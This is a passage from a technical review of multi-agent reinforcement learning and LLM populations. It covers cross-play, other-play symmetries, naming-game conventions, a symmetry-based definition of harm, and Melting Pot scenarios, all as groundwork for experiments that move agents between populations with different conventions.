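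Sriraman and colleagues trained agents with some partners that stuck to one convention and others that could switch between several. These agents learned to check whether a partner could be moved to a better convention. When the partner was committed to a poor one, they tried something else for three to six steps before giving in, while most other agents gave in within one to three. A newcomer that briefly keeps to its home habit may also be checking this, so early persistence doesn't have to mean that the habit is fixed.

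### Home and away, locals and newcomers

Ecologists have long used a similar table. To find out whether plants have adapted to where they grow, they run reciprocal transplants. They move seedlings from a valley to a hillside, for example, and others from the hillside to the valley, then see how each group does in both places. In a 2004 review, Tadeusz Kawecki and Dieter Ebert distinguished two ways to read the results. One compares a population at home with the same population away, and the other compares locals with newcomers in the same place.

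The two comparisons can disagree. Suppose population B has much better foragers than population A, and everyone who lives among them benefits:

| Berries collected by | Among hosts from A | Among hosts from B |
|---|---|---|
| **A forager from A** | 6 | 7 |
| **A forager from B** | 2 | 12 |

The forager from A does much worse in B than the locals do, and the same is true of a forager moved from B to A, which suggests that the populations' habits clash. Comparing the forager from A only with its own results at home would miss this, because it collects more in B than in A. Kawecki and Ebert preferred to test local adaptation by comparing newcomers with locals, because a comparison of home with away also picks up any difference in the quality of the two places. For agents, the quality of a place includes the skill of its inhabitants.

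To measure a moved agent's restraint, we need to compare its behavior with both its own behavior at home and that of the locals. Suppose a peaceful forager fires twice per episode at home and six times among violent hosts, while the locals there fire 50 times. The forager shoots three times as often as it did at home, so the move affected its restraint, but it still shoots far less often than the locals, so much of that restraint remained.

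Moving agents in both directions reveals more than moving them in only one. If a violent forager stops shooting as soon as it lives among peaceful ones, company strongly influences shooting, and the peaceful forager's restraint may depend on company too. Moving agents both ways also guards against mistaking an effect of berry colour for a general result. Newcomers might give up a taboo on red quickly because red berries are easy to spot, and an experimenter who moved only agents that avoid red would not notice this. The great tit experiment moved birds in both directions.

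### Different seeds and different training methods

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, including a network's starting weights. The random choices in runs with different seeds are independent, but the runs use the same algorithm, network design and rewards, so their agents may share habits that another method would not produce.

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore pair each agent with partners from other seeds of the same method, and separately with partners trained by other methods. They study zero-shot coordination, which means working with unfamiliar partners without a chance to learn about them first. The table gives scores for the same-method pairings, using agents trained by ordinary self-play with ten seeds. In the first game, four agents leave the centre of a small grid and have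 to reach four different goals. The others are kitchens in the cooking game Overcooked, where two agents prepare and deliver dishes.

| Game | With its own partners | With partners from other seeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Four goals** | 990 | 77 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 200 | 10 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 287 | 41 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 158 | 32 |
| **Cramped Room** | 253 | 187 |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 500 | 499 |

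Four agents can divide four goals among themselves in 24 ways, so agents that haven't trained together nearly always get in each other's way. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, the same training produced agents that work equally well with any partner. Whether there are conventions to transplant depends on the game, and a researcher can find out before building anything else by comparing how well agents perform with their training partners and with strangers.

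Agents usually did worse with partners that differed in both training method and seed than with partners that differed only in seed. Kang and colleagues report that most earlier methods lost a good deal of their score when the partners' training method changed. Testing across seeds alone can therefore overstate how well an agent fits in with new partners. Melting Pot, a suite of simulated worlds, goes further and keeps whole background populations out of training.

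A low score with a partner from another method may, however, reflect the partner's incompetence rather than a difference in conventions. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, one method scored 40 even with its own partners, while ordinary self-play scored 500. Any agent would do badly with such a partner. Comparing locals with newcomers helps separate the two causes, because an incompetent host lowers the scores of both groups.

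### Cars with no convention to transplant

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, looked for clashing conventions among simulated cars and found none. They trained a network to imitate human drivers in one city, such as Boston. Copies of the network then practised with one another on the map of a second city, such as Singapore, with a penalty for straying too far from the original imitation. The researchers repeated this with five random seeds and tested all 25 pairings of the resulting runs at many stages of training. At one late stage, cars reached their goals 94.3 per cent of the time, whether the other cars came from their own run or a different one. Results at the other stages were similar.

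Wang and colleagues attribute the similarity between the five runs to their shared starting point. All five began with the same imitation of human driving, and the penalty kept them near it. The map also gave the direction of traffic, so the cars could not choose which side to drive on, unlike the agents in the traffic game. Moving a car from one of these populations to another would reveal nothing about its conventions, because the cars already there would behave the same way.

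The cars may still have shared conventions. When the researchers put a single car among recorded human traffic, it reached its goal less often. They suggest that it had learned to merge and give way expecting others to cooperate, as its training partners did. The evidence is weak, because recorded cars can't brake for anyone, which would make driving among them difficult for any driver. But if the researchers are right, the five runs shared a convention that no comparison among them could have revealed. A cross-play matrix is flat both when the game has no conventions and when every run found the same one.

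### Language models that reach the same word

Shared starting points are an even bigger problem with LLM agents, which use a large language model to choose actions based on a written description of the situation. Researchers usually build a whole population from one model, so its members have identical weights and differ only in what they remember. They often study conventions with the naming game, in which two agents each pick a word from a list without seeing the other's choice and gain points if the words match. Each agent remembers only its last few meetings. After many meetings between changing partners, the population usually settles on one word.

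Separate runs often settle on the same convention. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli let populations choose between two names, with 40 runs for each pair of names. M beat Q, X beat Y and Alice beat Bob in every run. Only the choice between F and J was fairly even, with F winning 24 times. An agent moved between two of the populations that chose between Q and M would therefore find both using M.

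Testing agents individually doesn't rule this out, because agents that showed no preference alone still formed populations with a strong one, through their repeated meetings and what they remembered of them. According to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), larger populations are more predictable, and above a certain size every population that reaches agreement picks the same word. That size was two agents for one model choosing between "short" and "tall", but for another model choosing between "Black" and "White", chance still affected the outcome at around 10,000 agents.

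Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found even faster agreement in populations of 24 agents choosing from ten names. With five of the models, the agents matched in each of their first twenty meetings, always on the first name in the list. Every agent had seen the list in the same order, so they might have favoured either the name or its position. Bin Tareaf then shuffled the list separately for each agent. The five models now took between 75 and 129 meetings to agree, up from at most 50, but they still settled on the same name as before. They shared a preference for the name itself, and the fixed order had let them agree without the negotiation they would otherwise have needed.

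Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, shuffled the list for every choice and asked their model for a first choice 2,000 times to confirm that it picked the ten letters about equally often. These precautions make an accidental favourite less likely, but they can't exclude a preference that appears only once agents interact.

Most of these experiments used small or older models. Each model has its own biases, so anyone planning to move agents based on a current model between populations would need to measure that model's biases.

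### The dispute over memorised conventions

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that populations of LLM agents might not be forming conventions. They argued that a model was probably trained on text about coordination games and may reproduce how such experiments turn out. When they showed a model the instructions and questioned it, it identified a coordination game, gave repeating a successful move as the best strategy, and predicted rapid agreement. They also considered agreement trivial when the game's rules have agents keep the word that last matched.

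The original researchers responded in Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They say that knowing the game doesn't tell an agent which of two equally good words to choose. Every model they questioned also believed that it was playing against a single partner. If each pair kept its first successful word, different pairs would keep different words and the population would never agree. They also point out that a small group of agents that never give up a rival word can overturn an established one, which shouldn't happen if the models are following a memorised script towards a fixed result.

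The reply makes a good case that the agents respond to one another, but a weaker case that they could have settled on a different convention. Bin Tareaf's shuffled lists fit both points, since the agents needed time to agree but mostly reached the convention they would have reached anyway. That predictability is an obstacle for a transplant, because two populations can each arrive at a convention through real interaction and still end up with the same one.

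Bin Tareaf did find signs of a memorised script in another game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate, and people tend to defect more in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always the better choice. One model then cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but still defected in 32 per cent of the final rounds. An LLM agent can thus bring to its new group a habit that it did not learn in its old one.

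A further difficulty is that agents in many naming games remember only their last five meetings. Five meetings after a move, an agent retains nothing of its home population except that population's influence on its own recent choices. Because its weights are the same as its hosts', it will soon behave like them. Any reluctance to cause harm that the model acquired in training is stored in the weights, so it survives the move. The agent would therefore give up the convention and keep its restraint because of where each is stored, regardless of any distinction it draws between them. A fairer test would store both habits in the same way, for instance by training both into the weights of the home population.

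### Forcing populations apart

If random starting points don't produce different populations, the experimenter can train them to differ. For agents that learn by trial and error, Sriraman and colleagues list three methods, LIPO, CoMeDi and ADVERSITY, that reward a new population for doing well with its own members and badly with those of earlier populations. Other-play would have the opposite effect, because it prevents arbitrary conventions from forming.

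Kang and colleagues use a gentler push. They penalise the agents for entering certain states, such as standing on a particular square:

$$\tilde R = R - \alpha \, \mathbb{1}[s \in \tilde S]$$

$R$ is the ordinary reward, $\tilde S$ is the set of blocked states, and the agent loses $\alpha$ points whenever it enters one. Blocking different squares leads to different routes and divisions of labour. Blocking the square with the plates would produce agents that cook badly, so the method gradually stops blocking states that the task requires. Its purpose is to train agents that work well with any partner. In the game with four goals, these agents scored almost as well with partners from other seeds (957) as with their own (982). A transplant experiment would use the partners with different habits that the method produces as a by-product.

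Getting populations of LLM agents to settle on different conventions takes other methods. The simplest is to keep the populations small and have them choose between words the model is nearly indifferent to, such as F and J. Changing who meets whom occasionally helps too. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated agents with choice probabilities taken from four language models. They compared populations in which everyone could meet everyone with several kinds of network, including one that gave each agent only four neighbours. Leaving aside two cases that didn't reliably reach agreement, the same word won most runs on every network in 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair. Both exceptions came from GPT-4o. In one, populations of 10,000 chose between "she" and "he". They always settled on "she" when everyone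 could meet, but on "he" in 95 per cent of runs when each agent had four neighbours.

Several conventions can also persist in one network. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran 432 naming games among 16 agents with three neighbours each. More competing letters remained in networks with more separate clusters than in networks that mixed their members well. An experimenter could move an agent from one cluster to another within the same run, which would keep the model, instructions and training history constant.

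A more forceful method is to plant agents that never change their word. On the most uneven network that Passaro and colleagues tested, where a few agents had many neighbours, overturning a convention took a median of 3 per cent of the population when the planted agents held the well-connected positions, 16 per cent when they were placed at random, and 35 per cent when they held poorly connected positions. An experimenter could give two populations different words by planting such agents in only one of them.

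Planted agents complicate the transplant. If they stay, the newcomer meets some hosts that can't change their word and others that can. If the experimenter removes them, the remaining hosts may not keep the new word. Flint Ashery and colleagues report that some populations built from Llama 3.1 abandoned an established word for the one the model favoured, even without planted agents. A newcomer that arrived with the favoured word just before such a switch would seem to have converted its hosts. Before the transplant, the experimenter should therefore run the hosts without a newcomer for at least as long as the transplant will last, to check that they keep their convention.

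## Other-play and the meaning of an arbitrary convention

To build two populations with different conventions, an experimenter has to know which habits could have turned out differently. Researchers who build cooperative agents usually try to avoid such habits, because they make it harder for agents that trained separately to cooperate. Other-play, a training method that prevents some of these habits, relies on a mathematical test of whether a habit is arbitrary. The same test can help an experimenter choose which habits to track in a transplant.

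### Ten levers and a stranger

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, ask how companies could build agents, such as self-driving cars, that cooperate with those built by other companies. The companies may agree on a training method, but each trains its agents separately. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of getting these agents to work together from their first meeting. These agents are all trained for meeting strangers, whereas a transplanted forager's hosts have only ever dealt with one another.

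The simplest example has ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and both get 1 point if they choose the same lever. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so they can only guess, which earns them 0.1 points on average. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, it becomes the only lever they can single out without having agreed on anything, and they earn 0.9 every time if both choose it. If they guess among the other nine, they match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average.

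Ordinary self-play never finds this solution. A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine better levers and earns 1 point, but another pair will probably settle on a different lever. Training a newcomer with many such pairs doesn't help either, because the newcomer would learn to guess among the nine, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*.

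### Relabelling the game

The nine better levers are interchangeable, and the idea of a symmetry makes this precise. A symmetry $\phi$ is a way of relabelling the states, actions and observations of a game that leaves its dynamics and rewards unchanged:

$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a)$$

$$R(\phi(s), \phi(a), \phi(s')) = R(s, a, s')$$

Here $P$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R$ is the reward for that step. A similar equation holds for what the agents observe. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach the middle of a room. If we swap left and right both on the map and in the controls, the robot faces the same task. If we swap only the controls, it drives away from its goal, so that change is not a symmetry.

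A symmetry also turns one policy into another. In each relabelled situation, the relabelled policy $\phi(\pi)$ takes the relabelled version of the action $\pi$ would have taken in the original situation. In the game with stiff bushes, swapping red and blue turns a forager that goes to red into one that goes to blue.

Other-play looks for the policy that does best with relabelled partners:

$$\max_{\pi_1,\, \pi_2} \; \frac{1}{|\Phi|} \sum_{\phi \in \Phi} J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))$$

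Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two agents' policies, $J$ is their expected joint return, and $\Phi$ is the set of the game's $|\Phi|$ known symmetries. Training aims to maximise the average return over all relabellings of the second agent by these symmetries. Self-play instead maximises $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, with no relabelling.

In the lever game, the symmetries are all the ways to shuffle the nine levers worth 1 point. If both agents always pull the third lever, they score 1 point in self-play. Other-play shuffles the partner's levers at random, so the partner could pull any of the nine, and the average score is 1/9. No shuffle moves the lever worth 0.9, so two agents that pull it score 0.9 under both objectives.

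With the stiff bushes there is no such exception. Let the foragers go to red with probabilities $p$ and $q$, and relabel the partner half the time:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(1-q) + (1-p)q\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The result is one half whatever $p$ and $q$ are. Under self-play, a slight preference for red increased the reward and grew until both foragers always went to red. Under other-play, the same preference doesn't increase the reward, so training no longer pushes them towards either colour.

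The method needs only a small change to the training loop. At the start of each episode, the program draws a separate relabelling for each agent. One forager may see the world as it is while the other sees red bushes as blue. The program translates every observation before it reaches an agent's network and translates the chosen action back before carrying it out. The reward and the algorithm that updates the networks stay the same.

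### The results in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players use a limited supply of hints to tell one another about the colours and numbers of their cards, and score up to 25 points by stacking the cards of each of five colours in order. The colours are interchangeable, so the game has 120 symmetries. The researchers trained twelve agents with each of four methods. In the table, SAD is an existing algorithm for Hanabi, and the extra task is to predict whether a card is safe to play or discard.

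| Training method | With its own partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| **SAD** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **SAD with other-play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **SAD with the extra task** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **SAD with both** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

One of the SAD agents hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card. An agent from another run treated the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, and averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second.

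Other-play didn't remove every private code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean that its partner should play the fifth card. Shuffling the colours doesn't change that code, so the relabelling never disrupted it. A convention can be arbitrary in the everyday sense and still be unchanged by the symmetries that the researcher has listed.

### Ties and wider symmetries

Treutlein and colleagues found that this can happen even when the list of symmetries is complete. In their game, two agents each choose one of two levers in each of two rounds. They gain 1 point for a match and lose 1 for a mismatch, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round. They can only guess in the first round. If they happen to match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and either rule guarantees another match. If they don't match, they guess again. Two agents that follow the same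 rule score an average of 0.5 points over the two rounds, but an agent that repeats and one that switches lose an average of 0.5 when paired.

Other-play can't choose between the two rules, because it applies one relabelling to a whole episode. Swapping the levers turns an agent that repeats into another agent that repeats. Treutlein and colleagues showed that designers could solve the problem by training many policies and selecting the one with the highest score under a shared scoring function. They were unhappy with this solution because designers would have to agree on the scoring function, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid that kind of arbitrary agreement.

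Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, widen the set of relabellings. Each relabelling must turn the best self-play policies into others that score equally well, but it may change the individual steps and rewards. Two routes that collect the same total reward at different times can therefore count as alternatives. The researchers learn these relabellings from trained agents, so nobody has to list them in advance. With one training algorithm, agents from separate runs averaged 4.02 points in Hanabi without other-play, 8.61 with the 120 colour symmetries and 21.64 with 11 learned ones. The gain was less impressive in a kitchen from Overcooked V2, a revised version of the cooking game, where scores with strangers rose from 6.7 to 15.8 but scores with an agent's own partner fell from 162 to 28.

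In the game with two levers, the wider symmetries still don't map repeating onto switching. With three levers, this problem disappears because "switch" no longer specifies which lever to pull after a match, so repeating is the only rule that works between strangers. Whether a rule is arbitrary can therefore depend on how many other options there are.

Researchers can also keep agents from adopting arbitrary conventions without identifying any symmetries. Many training algorithms include an entropy bonus, which rewards agents for acting unpredictably so that they keep exploring. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) prove that, in a simplified form of learning, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which treats symmetric options alike. In Hanabi, agents trained by a standard algorithm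 with an unusually large bonus did almost as well with strangers as with their training partners. In some other games, a bonus that large produced very poor play.

With a high entropy bonus, training may have only one basin of attraction, in which case training with new random seeds will keep producing the same population. Someone who needs populations with different conventions for a transplant should try a lower bonus before anything more elaborate.

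### Agreeing on the spot

Preventing a convention in training doesn't give two agents anything to agree on when they meet. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, demonstrate this with a task in which two agents have to pick the same card out of five. The agents have seven steps to point at cards before each chooses privately. Agents trained by self-play always matched their own partners, but did no better than chance with strangers. Agents trained by other-play did no better than chance with anyone.

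The researchers then let each agent see where its partner's network was focusing its visual attention. They also added a training term that rewarded agents for attending to the objects their partner would look at next. These agents matched their own partners 87 per cent of the time and strangers 82 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the relabelling but kept the shared attention, performance with strangers fell back to chance. The method requires a program that picks out the relevant objects during training, and the researchers haven't tried it with people.

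A newcomer of this kind could switch to its hosts' choice within a single episode, without any change to its weights. It would have arrived with only a habit of following its partner's attention, so the quick switch would not show that it had given up a convention.

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to write a program that plays a game well with independently written partners. This approach needs neither relabelling nor a special training signal. The model has two hours to write and revise the program, and can test it only against itself. The finished program then plays without the model's help. On all six Overcooked V2 layouts tested, these programs did better with strangers than any earlier method in the comparison. On one layout that requires agents to establish a convention while they play, other-play agents scored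 175 with their own partners and –11 with strangers, while programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 and 218.

Such programs may still contain arbitrary conventions. Two copies of one model can find the same choice obvious, as the populations in the naming game did when they kept settling on the same word. Chirra and colleagues accept that shared knowledge from training may help. They also report that GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts, and that the models did well on two new ones. This makes it unlikely that the models had memorised solutions, but they could still break ties the same way. Programs written by different models also worked well together, although those models may have learned similar habits from similar text.

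### From shared rewards to harm

Hu and colleagues defined other-play for agents that share one reward, so any loss one agent causes the other is also its own. Treutlein and colleagues mention two robots on a collision course, which can each swerve left, swerve right or slow down. If we apply payoffs from an example by Forkel and colleagues, both robots get 2 if their swerves fit together, –2 if they clash and 1 if either slows down. Always swerving the same way earns 2 in self-play but averages 0 under other-play, so other-play favors slowing down. This spares the other robot a crash, but a purely selfish robot would also slow down.

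To separate the two motives, each agent needs its own payoff. None of these researchers uses symmetry to define harm, so the argument that follows is an inference from their definitions. It begins with an older definition by the mathematician John Nash, which Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*. A symmetry in Nash's sense may relabel the players as well as their actions, provided that each payoff moves with the player:

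$$u_i(a) = u_{\sigma(i)}(\phi(a))$$

Here $a$ lists what each player does, $u_i$ is the payoff of player $i$, and $\sigma(i)$ is the player who takes player $i$'s place. If $\sigma$ leaves every player in place, we can call a convention arbitrary when a symmetry turns it into a different convention, and each player's payoff is then the same under both. For example, nobody gains or loses if all foragers go to blue bushes instead of red ones.

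Now compare two situations that differ only in whether the first forager fires at the second. Being hit costs the second forager 35 points, and the equation above carries this difference over to the relabelled game:

$$u_2(\text{hold}) - u_2(\text{fire}) = 35$$

$$u_{\sigma(2)}(\phi(\text{hold})) - u_{\sigma(2)}(\phi(\text{fire})) = 35$$

A symmetry can change the colour of the beam, the action that fires it or the forager that gets hit, but it cannot pair hitting a forager with a harmless act, because somebody is still 35 points worse off.

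This result depends on preserving each player's payoff separately. Suppose a definition preserved only the group's total. If one forager stole berries from another, the thief would gain 4 points and the victim would lose 4, so the total would stay the same. Stealing and leaving the berries alone would then count as interchangeable.

### Cases that test the definition

Harm avoidance is not arbitrary by this definition, but neither are many habits unrelated to morality. The table applies the definition to habits from the earlier examples, assuming that nobody punishes a forager for eating red berries or for firing.

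| Habit | Can a symmetry turn it into an alternative? | Who loses if one agent breaks it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Meeting at red bushes** | Yes | The agent and its partner |
| **Avoiding red berries** | Yes | Nobody, if there is other food |
| **Pulling the 0.9 lever** | No | The agent and its partner |
| **Avoiding poison** | No | The agent |
| **Not firing at a rival to reach a bush** | No | The rival |

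Two agents trained by other-play would pull the 0.9 lever whichever populations they came from. That habit is as general as a moral rule, and so is the correct way to turn the crank of a music box, which three-year-olds enforced on both insiders and outsiders. So an experimenter who finds that a habit is not arbitrary still has to ask who would lose if the agent gave it up, and whether the agent itself would gain.

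Driving on the left raises another problem, because a newcomer that keeps left among drivers who keep right causes collisions. A symmetry switches all the drivers to the other side together, so it shows that the population's convention is arbitrary, but not that one driver can safely keep left elsewhere. The definition covers the behavior of a whole population, so it doesn't determine whether particular agents will cause harm when they meet.

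A convention can also be both arbitrary and harmful if we let players change places. One population might rob every forager drawn in green, while another robs every forager drawn in yellow. Swapping the two colours turns the first population into the second. A newcomer that switched from robbing green foragers to robbing yellow ones would have adopted the local convention without doing any less harm.

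Some disputes over sharing fit neither category. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, discuss a game in which two players both want to choose the same composer, Bach or Stravinsky. In one version, agreeing on Bach gives them 4 points and 1 point, while agreeing on Stravinsky gives them 2 each. No symmetry connects these outcomes, yet a population could settle on either, and each can be defended on principle, Bach for its larger total and Stravinsky for its equal split. A newcomer that held out for the equal split might lower its partner's score by 2 points for the sake of fairness. A transplant will be easier to interpret if its convention has alternatives that would give each player the same score as the convention does.

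Exact equality is a strict requirement, however. Tewolde and colleagues describe a game in which three colours are worth 12 points each and red is worth 10. If the three better colours were worth 11.9, 12 and 12.1 instead, the symmetry would be gone, but strangers might still do better to pick red, since slight uncertainty about the payoffs would make it risky to rely on a difference of 0.1. The same problem arises if red berries are slightly easier to see than blue ones. In a simulation, at least, the experimenter can make the payoffs exactly equal and put the same number of berries of each colour on the map.

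### Mirror-image hosts and convention-free controls

An exact symmetry also lets the experimenter make a host population without training a second one and hoping that it differs. The experimenter can copy the first population and swap red and blue in everything the copies see. The copies are as skilled and as peaceful as the originals but have the opposite colour habits, so if a forager from the original population does worse among them, the clash of conventions must be the cause. Swapping the colours for the newcomer alone also works, because relabelling an agent has the same effect as relabelling its partners in reverse, as Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024) show in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*.

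If the argument about harm is right, this trick can't turn peaceful hosts into violent ones. The experimenter would have to train a violent population separately, then swap its colours if they matched those of the newcomer's home population.

Hammond and colleagues also propose a measure of how much a population relies on conventions of this kind. It is the average change in two agents' score when one of them is relabelled:

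$$\mathbb{E} \, \big| J(\pi_1, \pi_2) - J(\phi(\pi_1), \pi_2) \big|$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over pairs of agents and relabellings. The score drops from 1 to 0 for two foragers that always meet at red bushes when the colours are swapped for one of them, but it doesn't change for foragers that ignore colour. In Hanabi, populations trained by ordinary self-play relied on colour far more than those trained by other-play. An experimenter could use the measure before a transplant to check that the home population has a coordination convention.

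Hammond and colleagues relabel an agent's partners at random, mainly to train adaptable newcomers. In a game with ten levers and two rounds, they trained an agent with five partners, each of which always pulled its own lever. The agent learned to copy its partner in the second round, but only for those five levers. When paired with partners that covered all ten, it averaged 0.6 points. An agent trained with relabelled partners averaged 1.1, the highest expected score when the first round is a guess.

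Such an agent would still make a poor subject for a transplant test, because its designer chose to vary the colours in training but not the effects of the beam. If the agent changed its diet after the transplant but kept its restraint, it would be reproducing a distinction that the designer had built into its training.

An agent trained by other-play is unsuitable for a different reason: it has no colour convention to give up. It may also do badly among hosts that have conventions. Chirra and colleagues paired several agents with a Hanabi program that follows conventions written by human players and scores 21 with copies of itself. Agents trained to avoid arbitrary conventions scored between 4.4 and 5.6 with it, while programs written by language models that had read the conventions scored between 18 and 20. Agents trained to avoid conventions don't always fail with hosts that have them,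 though, since one of these agents scored 19.7 with bots trained on records of human games.

Other-play agents are more useful as a control. Suppose the hosts always go to red bushes, the newcomer learned to go to blue ones, and the experimenter keeps shuffling the control agent's colours during the test. The control will meet a host about half the time. The newcomer will never meet one while it keeps its old convention, so if it meets hosts more than half the time, it has begun to follow them. The experimenter can also compare how often the two agents fire. If the newcomer fires much more than the control, the clash over colours may be provoking fights, and its shooting would be poor evidence that it had lost a general restraint.

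## Held-out background populations in Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds from DeepMind, includes ready-made populations of unfamiliar agents, so experimenters don't have to build every host population themselves. Some of these populations have an established habit that a visitor can adopt or ignore. Melting Pot is the closest thing researchers have to a standard tool for transplant experiments, but its main score measures only the tested agents' rewards, so visitors can score well by either adapting to their hosts or exploiting them.

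### A known world with unknown agents

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, build each test, called a scenario, from a substrate and a background population. The substrate is the physical world, meaning the map, the objects and the rules they obey. The background population consists of agents that the team trained in advance and that nobody else may train with. Researchers can train their own agents on the substrate for as long as they like, but those agents first meet the background population in the test, when their networks no longer change. The agents can still react to what they saw earlier in an episode because their networks have a memory.

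An agent in Melting Pot stays in a familiar place, unlike a migrating vervet, so the main difference between training and test is the other agents it meets. The design also saves work, because building a new game world takes a long time and adding new agents to an existing one is enough to create a different task. The first release had 21 game worlds, called substrates, for two to sixteen players, and more than 80 scenarios.

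### How designers make the hosts

The designer of a background population first decides how it should behave. The designer can then reward its agents for any event the simulation registers, such as eating an apple or hitting another player with a beam. If no single reward produces the right behaviour, the designer trains a network to pursue several goals on command, then writes a short script that chooses among them. In a game called Clean Up, for example, one background agent cleans a river only while other players are cleaning it.

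The background agents also have to cope with unfamiliar agents from other laboratories. Some of their training partners therefore learn from the game's ordinary rewards and are likely to resemble those agents. Finally, the designer runs 10 to 30 episodes with a fixed set of other agents, some of them unfamiliar, and discards any candidate that doesn't behave as trained.

With this method, an experimenter can train a chosen convention into the hosts instead of waiting for one to appear in a run with a new random seed, though the hosts may follow it for an odd reason. In one game, two players can share a room of apples if each guards an entrance and neither picks too many. Leibo and colleagues knew that agents of the time rarely learned to trust each other this far, so they made trustworthy partners by penalising the background agents for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room.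 This is good enough for hosts, which only have to behave consistently. A newcomer trained the same way would appear to respect its partner's share when it had only learned not to cross the line.

### The main score and the three modes

The main score is the average return of the tested agents:

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \, \mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Here $N$ is the number of players, $m$ is the number of tested agents among them, and $R_i$ is the return of player $i$. The indicator $c_i$ is 1 for a tested agent and 0 for a member of the background population. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over episodes and over which agents the program draws from each population. If one tested agent joins seven background agents and earns 20 points, the score is 20, whether the background agents earn 10 points each or nothing.

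A scenario is in visitor mode when background agents outnumber tested agents. One purpose of this mode is to test whether visitors can notice and follow the hosts' conventions without further training. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority, and the scenario tests whether their conventions persist when a few unfamiliar agents join. Some scenarios have equal numbers of both.

In universalization mode, the program draws one tested agent and fills every seat with copies of it, so there is no background population. This shows what would happen if everyone behaved that way, and it exposes agents that rely on others to do part of a job. In a game about running two chemical cycles, one set of agents averaged 237.9 points with their training partners but 1.5 with copies of themselves.

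Resident mode can reward agents for enforcing an arbitrary rule. In one scenario, the residents like red berries and one stranger keeps replanting bushes in green. Leibo and colleagues write that the residents should shoot the stranger with their beams to keep it from planting too much, so an agent that never fired would lose points.

### Scenarios that resemble a transplant

That game is Allelopathic Harvest, in which sixteen players share 348 berry plants in three colours. The more plants there are of one colour, the faster each of them ripens. For a colour with $b$ plants, each unripe plant ripens with probability $0.000005 \times b$ at every step. If nothing is ripe yet, about 0.2 berries ripen per step across the map when the three colours have equal shares, and about 0.6 when all the plants have the same colour. Everyone gains if the group agrees on a colour, although some players get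 2 points for a red berry and only 1 for any other.

In the visitor scenario, four agents that prefer red join twelve that plant green. The visitors do best by accepting green. If they managed to keep a quarter of the plants red, only about 0.38 berries would ripen per step, and the hosts would lose part of their harvest even without any shooting. Sticking to a foreign convention is therefore harmful in itself here, like driving on the wrong side of the road. Because the visitors arrive as a group, they can also keep up a home habit among themselves.

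Leibo and colleagues tested this scenario with three learning algorithms, including A3C, a standard method at the time. With each algorithm, they trained selfish agents, which learned from their own rewards, and prosocial agents, which learned from the average reward of all players. The selfish A3C agents scored 137.5 as visitors, more than twice the 63.8 they had scored in training. This doesn't prove that they planted green, since twelve hosts were planting it for them. The prosocial A3C agents scored only 14.0. They may have kept planting red, or they may have been so busy planting green that others ate most of the berries. The main score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

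Two other games have simpler conventions and only one visitor. In Bach or Stravinsky, half the players get 3 points when a pair agrees on Bach and 2 when it agrees on Stravinsky, and the other half get the reverse. The visitor joins seven hosts that all choose the same composer. In Pure Coordination, players collect one of three resources and score when they meet someone with the same one. Every match scores the same, so the choice of resource is arbitrary in the strict sense that swapping the resources is a symmetry of the game. The table compares a selfish A3C visitor with an exploiter, an agent that Leibo and colleagues trained directly in the test scenario to estimate how much a visitor could score.

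| Hosts always choose | A3C visitor | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 8.3 | 14.9 |
| **Stravinsky** | 1.7 | 6.5 |
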